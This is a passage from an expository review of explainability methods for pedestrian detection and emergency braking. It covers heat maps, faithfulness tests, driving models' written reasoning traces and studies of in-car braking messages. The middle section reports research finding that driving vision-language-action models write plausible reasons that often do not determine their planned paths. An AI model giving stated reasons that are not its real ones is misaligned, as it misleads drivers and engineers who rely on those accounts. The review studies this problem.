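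*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to explain missed objects, which Petsiuk and colleagues thought impossible because gradient methods would have no starting point. Detectors of the kind it studied produce many candidate boxes for every image and reject most of them. *DExT* starts from the candidate closest to the missed object and calculates the gradients of its class score. In one photograph, a detector had missed a person near a boat. The closest box had "background" as its most likely class and "person" as the second, and the heat map highlighted the whole person and part of the boat. In another, a detector gave a motorcycle a score of 0.13, below its threshold of 0.5, although the map clearly highlighted the tank and a handlebar grip.

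A more demanding test is whether the map can lead to a successful detection. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) divides the photograph into about 100 patches. Starting from an empty image, the software repeatedly adds the patch that most helps restore the correct box, while also checking how much the detection worsens when the chosen patches are removed from the full photograph. The test used everyday objects that a large detector called Grounding DINO had missed. When given only the search's highest-ranked patches, the detector found the object in 41 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent using D-RISE's ranking and 16 percent using Grad-CAM's. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version of the search that reached 44 percent.

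These successes are a kind of counterfactual. If the detector finds a person after the software has covered the rest of the street, something there was preventing the detection. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with an object that the detector had missed because of the corkboard around it. But more than half of the missed objects remained undetected, and the tests used 80 kinds of object rather than pedestrians in traffic. A car also couldn't solve the problem by covering the rest of the view, because it would first have to locate the person.

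A generated or staged counterfactual can test a more specific suspicion. If a person's score in SMIRK falls just short of the threshold, an engineer could change the colour of the person's jacket, the brightness of the background and the person's distance from a parked car, one at a time, and note which change lifts the score above the threshold. If changing the jacket alone does so in hundreds of images, the training set probably needs more clothes in the original colour. In a simulator like SMIRK's, the engineer can make each change directly and keep everything else identical.

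This is harder with a real photograph. STEEX can restyle the pedestrian only if its own labelling network has found the person the detector missed. OCTET needs no labels, but it first rebuilds the photograph from blobs. The engineer must check that the detector still misses the person in the rebuilt version, because otherwise the rebuilding, rather than the jacket, may have changed the result.

Heat maps do not show which component of the detector failed. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) trace each miss through the detector. They distinguish five mechanisms, each a failure of a particular component, and measure how often each occurs. These frequencies differed considerably between standard photo collections and images from robots, so engineers who study misses only in a standard collection may repair the wrong component.

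All of these methods depend on somebody knowing that a person was there. An engineer can get this from a labelled photograph, but a moving car has no such label. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, propose a monitor that tries to predict misses without explaining them. It compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a large general-purpose vision network and raises an alarm when the two diverge. In a test on everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3 percent of people in all images and 84.5 percent in the images that the monitor accepted. The rate was higher because the monitor set aside many of the images in which the detector did badly, not because the detector itself improved. A car would still need a way to respond to those images.

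### Testing whether a map is faithful

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's learned numbers with random ones. This erases what the network learned, so the heat map should look very different. With some widely used methods, it hardly changed. Those methods were largely tracing the edges of objects, and people had mistaken the outlines for the network's reasoning.

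Petsiuk and colleagues ran the same check on D-RISE, and the maps became unintelligible, as they should. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reported mixed results for gradient methods on detectors. Maps for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, contained a large checkerboard pattern that remained even after the researchers randomised the network. Maps for EfficientDet-D0, a newer detector, passed more of the checks. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that its hottest region mattered most.

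Deletion and insertion tests, like those that Xiang and colleagues ran on their built-in maps, come closer to that question. When the software removes the hottest pixels first, a faithful map makes the detector's score collapse quickly, so the area under the curve is small. When it adds them first to an empty image, a large area is better. Gu and colleagues give these results for objects that Grounding DINO had detected correctly:

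| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ODAM (gradients, one map per object) | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| D-RISE | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Patch search by Chen and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| PhaseWin | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The search methods have an advantage on the insertion test because they choose patches by nearly the same measure. Grounding DINO also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage by mixing the image with a text description of what to look for, which disturbs the gradients. But D-RISE also beat Grad-CAM on YOLOv3, which uses no text, by 0.56 to 0.41 on insertion.

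The most relevant test for braking used pedestrians filmed from moving vehicles. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, a quick method that maps the strongest overall pattern in one layer of the network, regardless of the object being explained. The test used a standard detector, YOLOv8s, and 300 detected pedestrians from each of two datasets, PIE and JAAD. The D-RISE maps were much more faithful, with an average deletion area of 0.112 compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM (lower is better). They concentrated on the pedestrian, while the heat in EigenCAM's maps spread over the surroundings.

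Florez-Zela also found a flaw in the way researchers use the deletion score. They read a smaller area under the deletion curve as a sign of a more faithful explanation, but the area also depends on the detection's starting score. A score that starts at 0.3 has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.8, so it usually leaves a smaller area. The correlation between the area and the starting score was 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE. Differences in starting score mostly explain why the area in the PIE images was 0.083 for the pedestrians detected with the least confidence and 0.200 for those detected with the most.

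When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the D-RISE maps were still less faithful in PIE than in JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048 across the middle of the range. The detector and method were the same for both sets of footage, so a carmaker that has validated its heat maps on one city's streets cannot assume they are equally faithful in another.

This test did not measure how faithful a map would be for pedestrians the detector missed, because it excluded them. Florez-Zela drew 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset and kept only those the detector had found, counting even detections with a confidence of 0.001. This left 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD, so about 27% of the PIE pedestrians and 21% of the JAAD pedestrians had no matching box.

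Deletion tests also have a more general weakness. A street scene with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training images, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the missing part was important. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing the pixels ranked most important and retraining the network on the altered images. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), several methods then did hardly better than a random ranking of pixels. The same review cites evidence that image changes too small for people to notice can alter a saliency map.

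Other researchers compare heat maps with human attention. In *On the Road to Clarity*, Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) studied a network that predicts what a pedestrian in a traffic simulator will see next. Such predictions might one day help a driver assistance system give early warnings. The network's heat maps scored 0.53 on average, where zero means no better than chance, so they agreed only modestly with where people looked. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because the network may use different evidence from a person, in which case a faithful map should disagree with human attention.

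### From explanation to better judgement

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 participants with a basic knowledge of explainable machine learning to judge whether a model's alerts were right. The study was not about driving. In its first experiment, 102 undergraduates used census data to judge whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They saw ten cases first without SHAP scores and then with them. They answered 59 percent correctly without the scores and 61 percent with them, an insignificant difference, and reported about the same mental effort. Across the whole study, SHAP explanations did not significantly improve alert processing.

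When an explanation seemed counterintuitive, the participants typically trusted the model's confidence less, but this did not make them noticeably more accurate. An engineer who sorts recorded braking events into real emergencies and ghost braking has a similar task, though the engineer works with images and has more expertise. The study is a reason to measure whether explanations help with that task before relying on them.

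These methods may be more useful for choosing the next experiment than for judging a single event. A gradient map quickly shows an engineer which part of the scene to look at. D-RISE takes longer but is better supported by the tests, and it works on both false and missed detections. Shapley values can show that a system relies heavily on one sensor or that part of the scene lowered a person's detection score. A counterfactual can suggest a specific cause, such as dark clothing, which the engineer can check on many other images.

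A heat map centred on the right person does not prove that the detector recognised that person. In the photographs of the missed person and the missed motorcycle, the heat map highlighted the right object, but the detector still rejected it. As with PIEDet's built-in maps, rescaling can also make the heat map for a score of 0.13 look as strong as the one for 0.83.

Even when a detection is correct, the detector may have relied on the wrong feature of the person. The blue dot sat at the corner of the hydrant's box, so on a coarse map its heat could easily have been mistaken for heat on the hydrant. A pedestrian detector might similarly depend on a rucksack or a reflective strip that most people in its training images wore. The heat would fall on the person in every test photograph, but the detector would miss somebody who crossed the road without that item.

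The map also explains only the detector's part of the decision. SMIRK detected the construction worker in many images but then rejected him as unfamiliar, and a D-RISE map of those detections could still have been faithful. Tracking could also lose a person the detector had found, or the software could miscalculate the time to collision. In each case, the car would fail to brake for someone the heat map had marked correctly.

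## Are the reasons a driving model gives in words its real reasons?

Heat maps and counterfactuals usually need an engineer to interpret them, but a sentence such as "the car stops because a pedestrian is crossing" does not. Researchers have trained driving models to produce such sentences since at least 2018. The models in this section are built for automated driving, not emergency braking. A carmaker that added written reasons to an emergency braking system would still have to check whether they faithfully described why the system braked.

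### Captions tied to attention

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system made of two networks. The first, the controller, takes dashcam images and the car's current motion. It divides the view into a 12-by-20 grid and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Cells with a weight near zero have almost no influence on what follows. The controller uses the weighted cells to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. The second network takes these two predictions and features from the images, and writes a description and a reason word by word. If the controller predicts hard braking and gives most of the weight to a figure in the road, the second network is likely to write "the car stops" and "because a pedestrian is crossing".

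Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the caption network. The strongly aligned version receives the image only through the controller's attention weights. The weakly aligned version has its own attention map, but training penalises differences between that map and the controller's. The rationalising version has its own map and no such penalty. Because the rationalising version still receives the predicted acceleration, it can pick out anything in the image that usually goes with slowing down. In one video, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front. The aligned versions produced captions about a slow car ahead, while the rationalising version produced one saying that the car was turning right.

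Human judges rated only how plausible the reasons were, and the three versions scored about the same, even though the rationalising version's caption network did not use the controller's attention. Of each version's reasons for 250 stretches of video, at least two of three judges accepted 165 from the weakly aligned version, 160 from the rationalising version and 156 from the strongly aligned one.

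Alignment is also a weak guarantee because it shows which region mattered, as a heat map does, but not what in that region mattered. The cells that contain a pedestrian may also contain a crosswalk and another car's brake lights. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attended region might not affect the output.

### A reason written before the plan

Newer systems use one model for both jobs. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, and often text, and produces a driving plan and a written reasoning trace. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that first writes a trace and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds, with one point every tenth of a second. Each trace has an action, a target and a reason, a format NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. In "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", the action is stopping, the target is the pedestrian and the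 reason is that the pedestrian is in the crosswalk.

NVIDIA designed the training labels to avoid faults in earlier datasets, such as vague advice to be cautious or reasons that refer to events later in the video. Annotators choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, which includes yielding to pedestrians. They then note the objects that led to the decision, using only what was visible before it, and combine the decision and its causes into a sentence. People wrote some of the labels and other AI models produced the rest.

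NVIDIA tested *Alpamayo-R1* in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to go from input to plan. The company presents it as a step towards Level 4 automation, in which the system drives without relying on a human to take over. A newer version, Alpamayo-1.5, followed in 2026 with the same basic design and additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs instead of only training it to imitate examples.

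Writing the trace first makes it possible for the words to influence the path, but does not ensure that they do. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets out the calculation in such models as a product of two probabilities:

P(trace and path, given images) = P(trace, given images) × P(path, given trace and images)

The model uses the images both to write its reason and to plan the path. If the path depends almost entirely on the images, the model can write a sensible reason that has little or no effect on the path. Researchers have to measure whether this happens.

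### Editing the reason

One way to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is to change its written reasoning, or trace, while keeping the images the same. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, argues that removing a critical object from the trace should change the path in a predictable way. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the trace a model had written, fed it back and let the model plan again. One edit replaced the sentence about yielding to the pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear and the car should keep its speed.

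Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each trace without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average distance between the old and new paths, in metres, for the three models they tested on the same set of real driving events:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
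|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the trace | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with dots of the same length | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed phrase | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank out the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the text of AutoVLA, a model from another research group, had more effect than reversing the text's meaning. Similarly, in a fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but its largest response was only a fifth of its response to blank cameras.

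By a rough calculation, if two cars are side by side at 50 km/h and one brakes as hard as in the earlier stopping-distance example while the other keeps its speed, they are on average about 31 m apart over the next 6.4 seconds. Most of the scenes called for much smaller changes than an emergency stop, so the expected average is below 31 m. Still, 0.60 m would be surprisingly small if the plan had regularly followed the edited text.

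A trace can also improve driving without being the reason for it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) disabled Alpamayo-R1's trace by cutting it off after one token (a word or part of a word). On undisturbed images, the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's rose from 2.01 to 2.31 m, which suggests the text is useful. But Manalu and colleagues found that replacing the trace with a row of dots changed this model's path far less than deleting it did, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from the words. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that their experiment lacked a control with meaningless filler text.

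### Does the car go where the trace points?

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the paths that followed them. They selected scenes in which the trace committed the car to moving left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, so for these two models the trace predicted the direction about as well as chance.

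The test may be somewhat unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their traces often describe a nudge, a brief shift within the lane to pass an obstacle before returning to the middle. A path that nudges right and then follows a gentle left-hand bend ends on the left. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many were turns, which are easier to score. The test also left out braking. A test for pedestrian braking should measure how often the planned speed falls after a trace that includes a decision to stop.

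AutoVLA's results show why one test is not enough. Its paths nearly always agreed with its stated direction, yet changing the content of the trace hardly changed the paths. Probably the same images and driving instructions determine both the trace and the path. Such a trace would give a passenger a reliable description of what the car was about to do but a poor explanation of why.

Reinforcement learning has not clearly solved the problem. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning trace and action in *Alpamayo-R1* by 37 percent. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* examined this kind of training in a leading driving model and found a tension between better driving and better reasoning. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo trained with reinforcement learning responded more strongly to edited decisions than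 the released version trained without it, but was no better at following its own stated direction.

Good answers about a scene do not guarantee good plans either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a street scene affect the car. For example, a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk does not affect the car yet, but would after one step into the road. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, scores on these questions did not correlate with the accuracy of the planned paths.

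### Changing what the cameras see

The other approach is to change the images and let the model write a new trace. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the object, an encouraging sign that the models were not just repeating stock phrases. However, the planned paths did not always change to match the new traces. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original trace described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. After the edit, its trace described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the planned path was almost the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no overall rate.

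Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the whole image instead. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded drives, first with clean images and then with artificial fog, darkness, glare or four strengths of camera noise. They counted a reasoning trace as changed if even one word differed, which happened in 5,443 of 15,968 comparisons. The path deviated by 21.8 m on average when the trace had changed and by 4.1 m when it had not.

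These distances are much larger than the typical gap between two paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculate deviation by squaring the gap at each of the 64 points, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the gap is the same at every point, the result is eight times that gap. An average deviation of 21.8 m would then correspond to a gap of about 2.7 m at each point, and 4.1 m to about half a metre. They treat any deviation over 5 m as unsafe and describe it as enough to carry a car across several lanes, but 5 m would correspond to a gap of only about 0.6 m at each point.

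A change in the trace is still a useful warning sign. Used as an alarm, it caught 65 percent of the deviations over 5 m and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. But the alarm works by comparing each trace with the one for a clean image, which a car in fog doesn't have. Even when the image was badly degraded, the model would write that the lane ahead was clear and express no doubt, so the wording of the trace gave no warning either.

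A second NVIDIA study, *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about which explanations safety standards call for, but it also examined the larger deviations. It used the same 1,996 drives, with seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the path shifted most, 19,461 in all, at least one field of the trace changed 48.4 percent of the time. In the other 10,000 or so cases, the model planned a considerably different path but gave the same action, target and reason as before.

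In one such case, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed, and the researchers altered the brightness of the image. The path shifted by more than twice the amount needed to enter the top quarter, but no field of the trace changed, so an engineer who monitored only the text would have seen nothing unusual.

The 48.4 percent figure does not show that the trace is true in about half of the cases and false in the rest. An unchanged trace can be correct for both paths, because "stop for the pedestrian" describes gentle braking from far away as well as hard braking at the last moment, and the three fields cannot record how hard or how soon the car brakes. A trace that changed along with the path need not have caused the shift, since the disturbed image could have altered both separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj make the same point about their own correlation.

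The figure is also weak evidence about collisions, because the disturbances were artificial, the study covered one model, and a path that differs from the original is not necessarily worse. But the result does show that an unchanged trace is not evidence of an unchanged plan. This would matter a great deal in emergency braking, which depends heavily on timing.

### Whose reasons are in the training text?

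A model learns to write reasons from sentences that people wrote. Kim and colleagues collected such sentences in a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), which has 77 hours of dashcam video and more than 26,000 labelled actions. Online workers watched the videos, imagined that they were driving instructors, and typed what the driver was doing and why. They had no access to the driver's thoughts, and Kim and colleagues say that the labels are observers' rationalisations. Forms of "pedestrian" appear only 649 times in the reasons, compared with 7,486 for "traffic" and 6,116 for "light".

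*NARRATE* (Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected drivers' explanations of their own driving. Thirty-five experienced drivers, five of them driving instructors, each drove an ordinary car without driver assistance along a set route in Brisbane for about 40 minutes. A researcher in the front seat asked for explanations after a manoeuvre, when it was safe to talk. After the drive, the participants watched 15-second clips of other events and explained what they had done, why, what they had noticed and what could otherwise have happened. The study produced 2,050 explained events, and the driver slowed down in nearly half of them.

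About 70 percent of the drivers' explanations included something the driver expected to happen, such as a car behind failing to stop in time. However, annotators disagreed about what counts as an expectation. On a shared sample, one found expectations in 72 percent of explanations, another in 60 percent and a third in only 13 percent. A single annotator labelled about 85 percent of the events, so the 70 percent figure depends heavily on that person's judgment.

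For 861 of the events, an engineer in the back seat postponed the questions because talking would have been unsafe or impractical. Nearly all explanations for these events came after the drive, with the video as a reminder. Sudden braking for a pedestrian would probably be in this group. A driver who brakes by reflex and explains it half an hour later may well be reconstructing a reason from the video, much as the online workers did.

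Even if the driver's account is perfectly accurate, a model trained on it may give reasons that differ from what causes its driving. Engineers train the model until its words resemble the label and its path resembles the recorded drive, but this training doesn't require the words and the path to have the same cause. Suppose that in most training videos with a person on a crosswalk, the car in front is also braking. The model could learn to slow down for brake lights and to write "pedestrian" because the label contains that word. Both outputs would match their targets, and the trace would look right in almost every test. But if a person crossed with no other cars on the road, the model might write that it was yielding to the pedestrian while its path continued at full speed.

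A model's false reasons are harder to spot because human explanations are worded so uniformly. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,392 explanations from BDD-X, which averaged 13.8 words. Most followed a few patterns, typically an agent, an action and sometimes a cause, as in "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross". Explanations involving pedestrians relied on a small set of words such as "pedestrian", "crossing" and "crosswalk". When drivers had reacted to a hazard, the reason was usually one short clause. A model that has learned these patterns can produce a natural-sounding reason for almost any stop, so fluent wording is very weak evidence that the reason is true.

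The same regularity could be useful in a simpler system. The *X-Blocks* study suggests choosing from a small set of sentence templates and filling in the details. In a modular braking system like SMIRK, ordinary software could do this without a language model, using the values that triggered the brakes to produce "Braking for a pedestrian, 1.1 seconds ahead". The sentence would be faithful to every step after the detector, but like the "pedestrian detected" message imagined for the Sentra, it could still be wrong about what was in the street.

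## Do messages at the moment of braking help the driver?

A message such as "Braking for a pedestrian" could help the driver better understand why the car braked, trust the system more, feel less alarmed, or drive more safely over the next few seconds. It may also do none of these, even if it accurately reports the software's decision. Researchers have to measure these outcomes separately because a message can improve one and worsen another. Most have measured trust and comfort, usually among passengers in a simulated automated car or people watching videos of one. Only a few experiments had people drive.

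### Announcing the brakes

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) is the closest test of emergency braking. In the study, 64 university students drove a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. They steered and used the pedals themselves on a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and highway, but the car braked by itself if debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. The simulator could not move, so it played a braking sound and pushed back on the brake pedal.

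The researchers divided the students into four equal groups. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the last heard nothing. The voice spoke about a second before the car braked and was intended as advance notice. None of the messages mentioned a pedestrian.

Koo and colleagues recorded six driving measures: collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed between the groups. Students who heard "Car is braking" ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence. "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference compared with silence. According to the paper's abstract, this message led to better driving, but the results support that only in comparison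 with "Car is braking".

The researchers suggest that the message "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how responsible the students felt. The difference could also be due to chance, because testing six measures makes a chance difference more likely. A common correction for this requires a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the messages had no effect) below 0.0083, but the paper's test statistic corresponds to about 0.011.

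Even if the effect is real, it concerns steering. The groups did not differ in collisions, which emergency braking is meant to prevent, although groups of 16 are too small to show a difference in rare events.

The students made the fewest excursions when they heard the full sentence, but they also felt worst with it. They felt best with "Obstacle ahead" alone. Only the direction of the result on feelings is usable, because the printed averages are in the opposite order to the text and the p-value does not match the test statistic. The groups that heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable than the other two groups did. Their combined score was 24.3, compared with 21.4, apparently out of 40.

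Koo and colleagues conclude that a car should give both the action and the reason in critical situations, even if drivers dislike it. Their evidence is limited for such a general recommendation, since it comes from one driving measure in a group of people aged 18 to 27. But other research also suggests that drivers may not prefer the message that serves them best. Wang's dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports a simulator study with 39 drivers of cars that drive themselves under some conditions. The drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to road hazards.

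### Is there time for a sentence?

Reviews of this research generally recommend explaining an action before the car takes it. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a Queensland University of Technology systematic review of 59 articles, recommends this too and finds that giving the reason for an action works better than describing the action. It does not establish the best timing.

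Much of the case for explaining an action before taking it comes from studies of automated cars. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car, which did all the driving. Each person took four drives. In one, the car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, for example with "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In another, it explained them within a second afterwards. In a third, it asked permission to act, and in the fourth it gave no explanation.

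People trusted the car most when it explained its action before acting. Giving an explanation was not enough to raise trust, since average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was no different from trust in the drives without an explanation. Timing did not significantly change anxiety or mental workload. Asking for permission did not help much, and participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted.

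Each kind of drive had its own three events, none of which involved a pedestrian. For example, the "before" drive included an approaching police vehicle, and the "after" drive included a truck that stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have come from the events.

The larger problem for emergency braking is the seven seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 m in that time, and a person who will be in its path seven seconds later may still be walking along the pavement. As the earlier calculation showed, a car at this speed on a dry road can wait until 1.1 seconds before impact to command full braking, and it then stands still about 1.8 seconds after the command. Speech is slow by comparison. At an ordinary rate of about 4.5 syllables a second, spoken messages take roughly this long:

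| Spoken message | Time to say it | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| "Car is braking" | 0.9 s | 12 m |
| "Obstacle ahead" | 1.1 s | 15 m |
| "Braking for a pedestrian" | 1.8 s | 25 m |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 2.4 s | 34 m |
| "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." | 2.9 s | 40 m |

If the voice starts when the software commands the brakes, the full sentence from the Koo experiment ends more than half a second after the car has stopped. The template sentence "Braking for a pedestrian, 1.1 seconds ahead" would take about 3.3 seconds to say, three times as long as the 1.1 seconds in the message.

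If the message started earlier, the car would announce many emergencies that never happened. The voice would have to start 3.9 seconds before impact, when the person is 54 m away, for the driver to hear all of "Braking for a pedestrian" and have one second to respond before the last moment at which the car can still stop. The software would then be predicting what someone will do several seconds ahead, and many people who walk towards a kerb stop there. When a person steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead, the car cannot start the message that early.

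Word order matters too. With a lead of one second, students in the Koo experiment would have heard "Car is braking" before the brakes took hold, and the reason only while the car was slowing down. They were about to feel the braking anyway. Messages in the experiment by Du and colleagues mostly gave the reason first, which makes more sense if the car may cut the sentence short.

*When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car agent should speak, cites evidence that what passengers are doing also affects how they receive different kinds of explanation. Drivers in an emergency are already occupied with the road, and some will be braking or steering when a spoken message begins.

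### Tones, icons and false alarms

A driver who already knows what a tone means can respond as soon as it starts, which gives it a practical advantage over a sentence. For speech, Koo and colleagues similarly recommend short messages whose meaning the driver has learned in advance. A dashboard icon can stay lit after the car has stopped, but the driver has to look away from the road to read it. Seat vibration avoids this, though it carries even less information.

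Alyamani, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms*, tested such signals on 48 people who drove a full-size simulator. The car did not brake automatically, so the experiment shows how drivers respond to an alert alone, not to one combined with braking. One group of 12 received no alerts. The other groups received a beep with a dashboard icon, the icon with seat vibration, or all three. Each person encountered eight jaywalking pedestrians, and the groups with alerts also received two false alarms, one beside a parked truck and one near people walking along the street. The researchers had not told participants about the alert system beforehand.

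The alerts seem to have helped most when drivers were likely to overlook the pedestrian. When someone crossed from the left, around 80 percent of drivers stopped after an alert, and none stopped without one. The alert came when the pedestrian was 200 feet (61 m) away, or about 4.5 seconds at 30 mph. In another type of crossing, it came at 160 feet, or about 3.6 seconds, and only about a third of drivers stopped, though this was still more than the two who stopped without an alert. Less than a second of extra warning may therefore matter a great deal. Drivers who stopped after an alert also left more room, 50 to 60 feet on average compared with 31 feet without one.

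The paper calls these improvements significant, but its printed p-values range from 0.061 to 0.333, all above the usual limit of 0.05. The tests appear to use one average for each type of crossing instead of each driver's results, which leaves very little data and could hide a real effect. The experiment also cannot show which signal is best, because the three combinations did not differ reliably.

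Two of the ten alerts were false alarms. Drivers braked in about 20 percent of these, and one driver came to a complete stop with no pedestrian there. Among the 36 people who had received alerts, 18 said the false alarms made them more cautious and eight said they were distracted. Thirteen were confused, and ten of these wondered whether they had missed a pedestrian. Seven lost some trust in the system, and three said they began to ignore the alerts. Three others reported stress or anxiety, all of them in the group that received every signal at once.

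Some of the added caution may be welcome on a street full of pedestrians, but the confusion is harder to defend. A spoken reason can clear up an alarm that the driver does not understand only if the reason is right. If the car had said "pedestrian" as well as beeping, the ten drivers who wondered whether they had missed someone would have had even more reason to keep looking.

The conditions of the experiment also favored the system. Drivers tested by Alyamani and colleagues received four correct alerts for every false one within half an hour, whereas on real roads false alarms may far outnumber real emergencies. Even so, seven of the 36 drivers lost some trust.

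### Detail and reassurance

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people to imagine being passengers in 38 driving videos and rate how necessary an explanation was. The participants tended to agree that near-crashes needed one. They disagreed widely about ordinary driving, and aggressive drivers gave ratings 18 percent lower than cautious drivers did.

*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) examined how the level of detail in explanations affects passengers. In the study, 39 people took two virtual-reality rides in a Level 4 car. On one ride the explanations were vague, referring to pedestrians as "road users" and saying at a red light that the car would stop "because of the traffic sign". On the other ride they named the kind of road user and the colour of the light. This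 detail also exposed a small mistake, as one of the 22 explanations misidentified a car as a van.

Specific explanations made almost no difference to how safe or anxious passengers felt compared with vague ones. On a seven-point scale, perceived safety averaged 4.89 with vague explanations and 4.93 with specific ones, while anxiety averaged 2.81 with vague explanations and 2.79 with specific ones. But specific explanations made passengers more inclined to take over the driving, averaging 3.31 compared with 2.79. Omeiza and colleagues think the detail helped passengers judge the car's decisions and notice where they would have driven differently.

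Wanting to take over is at most frustrating for a passenger who cannot do so, but a driver whose car is braking can still use the pedals and steering wheel. A specific message helps if it prompts the driver to brake harder for a real pedestrian. If it prompts them to swerve into the next lane, the effect depends on who is in that lane. If they accelerate because they think the message is wrong, the effect depends on whether they have overlooked someone. The experiment measured only the wish to take over, so it cannot show which response is most common.

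The paper also concludes that both kinds of explanation made passengers feel safer and less anxious. Many passengers said so in their comments, but the study had no ride without explanations for comparison. The wider evidence on anxiety is mixed. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), a systematic review, found that anxiety fell in most studies when the car gave explanations, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Du and colleagues found no effect, but they point to an earlier simulator experiment in which people were driving, an emergency braking system intervened, and advance alerts reduced anxiety. They suggest that unexplained braking is more disturbing to someone controlling the car, which would make a message more valuable in emergency braking than in an automated car.

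A car could also try to calm people directly. For *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) recruited 270 people online. Each person watched three versions of a video in which an automated car followed another vehicle, changed lanes or braked in an emergency. One version gave only the car's status or decision, one added a neutral reason, and one added the reason in soothing, sympathetic language.

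The neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and the soothing one by 0.34, but the two did not differ significantly. Soothing language produced the most positive feelings. Neither kind of reason changed people's intention to use such a car. The effects were about the same for emergency braking as for following another vehicle, which Jin and colleagues partly attribute to the difficulty of conveying urgency in a video.

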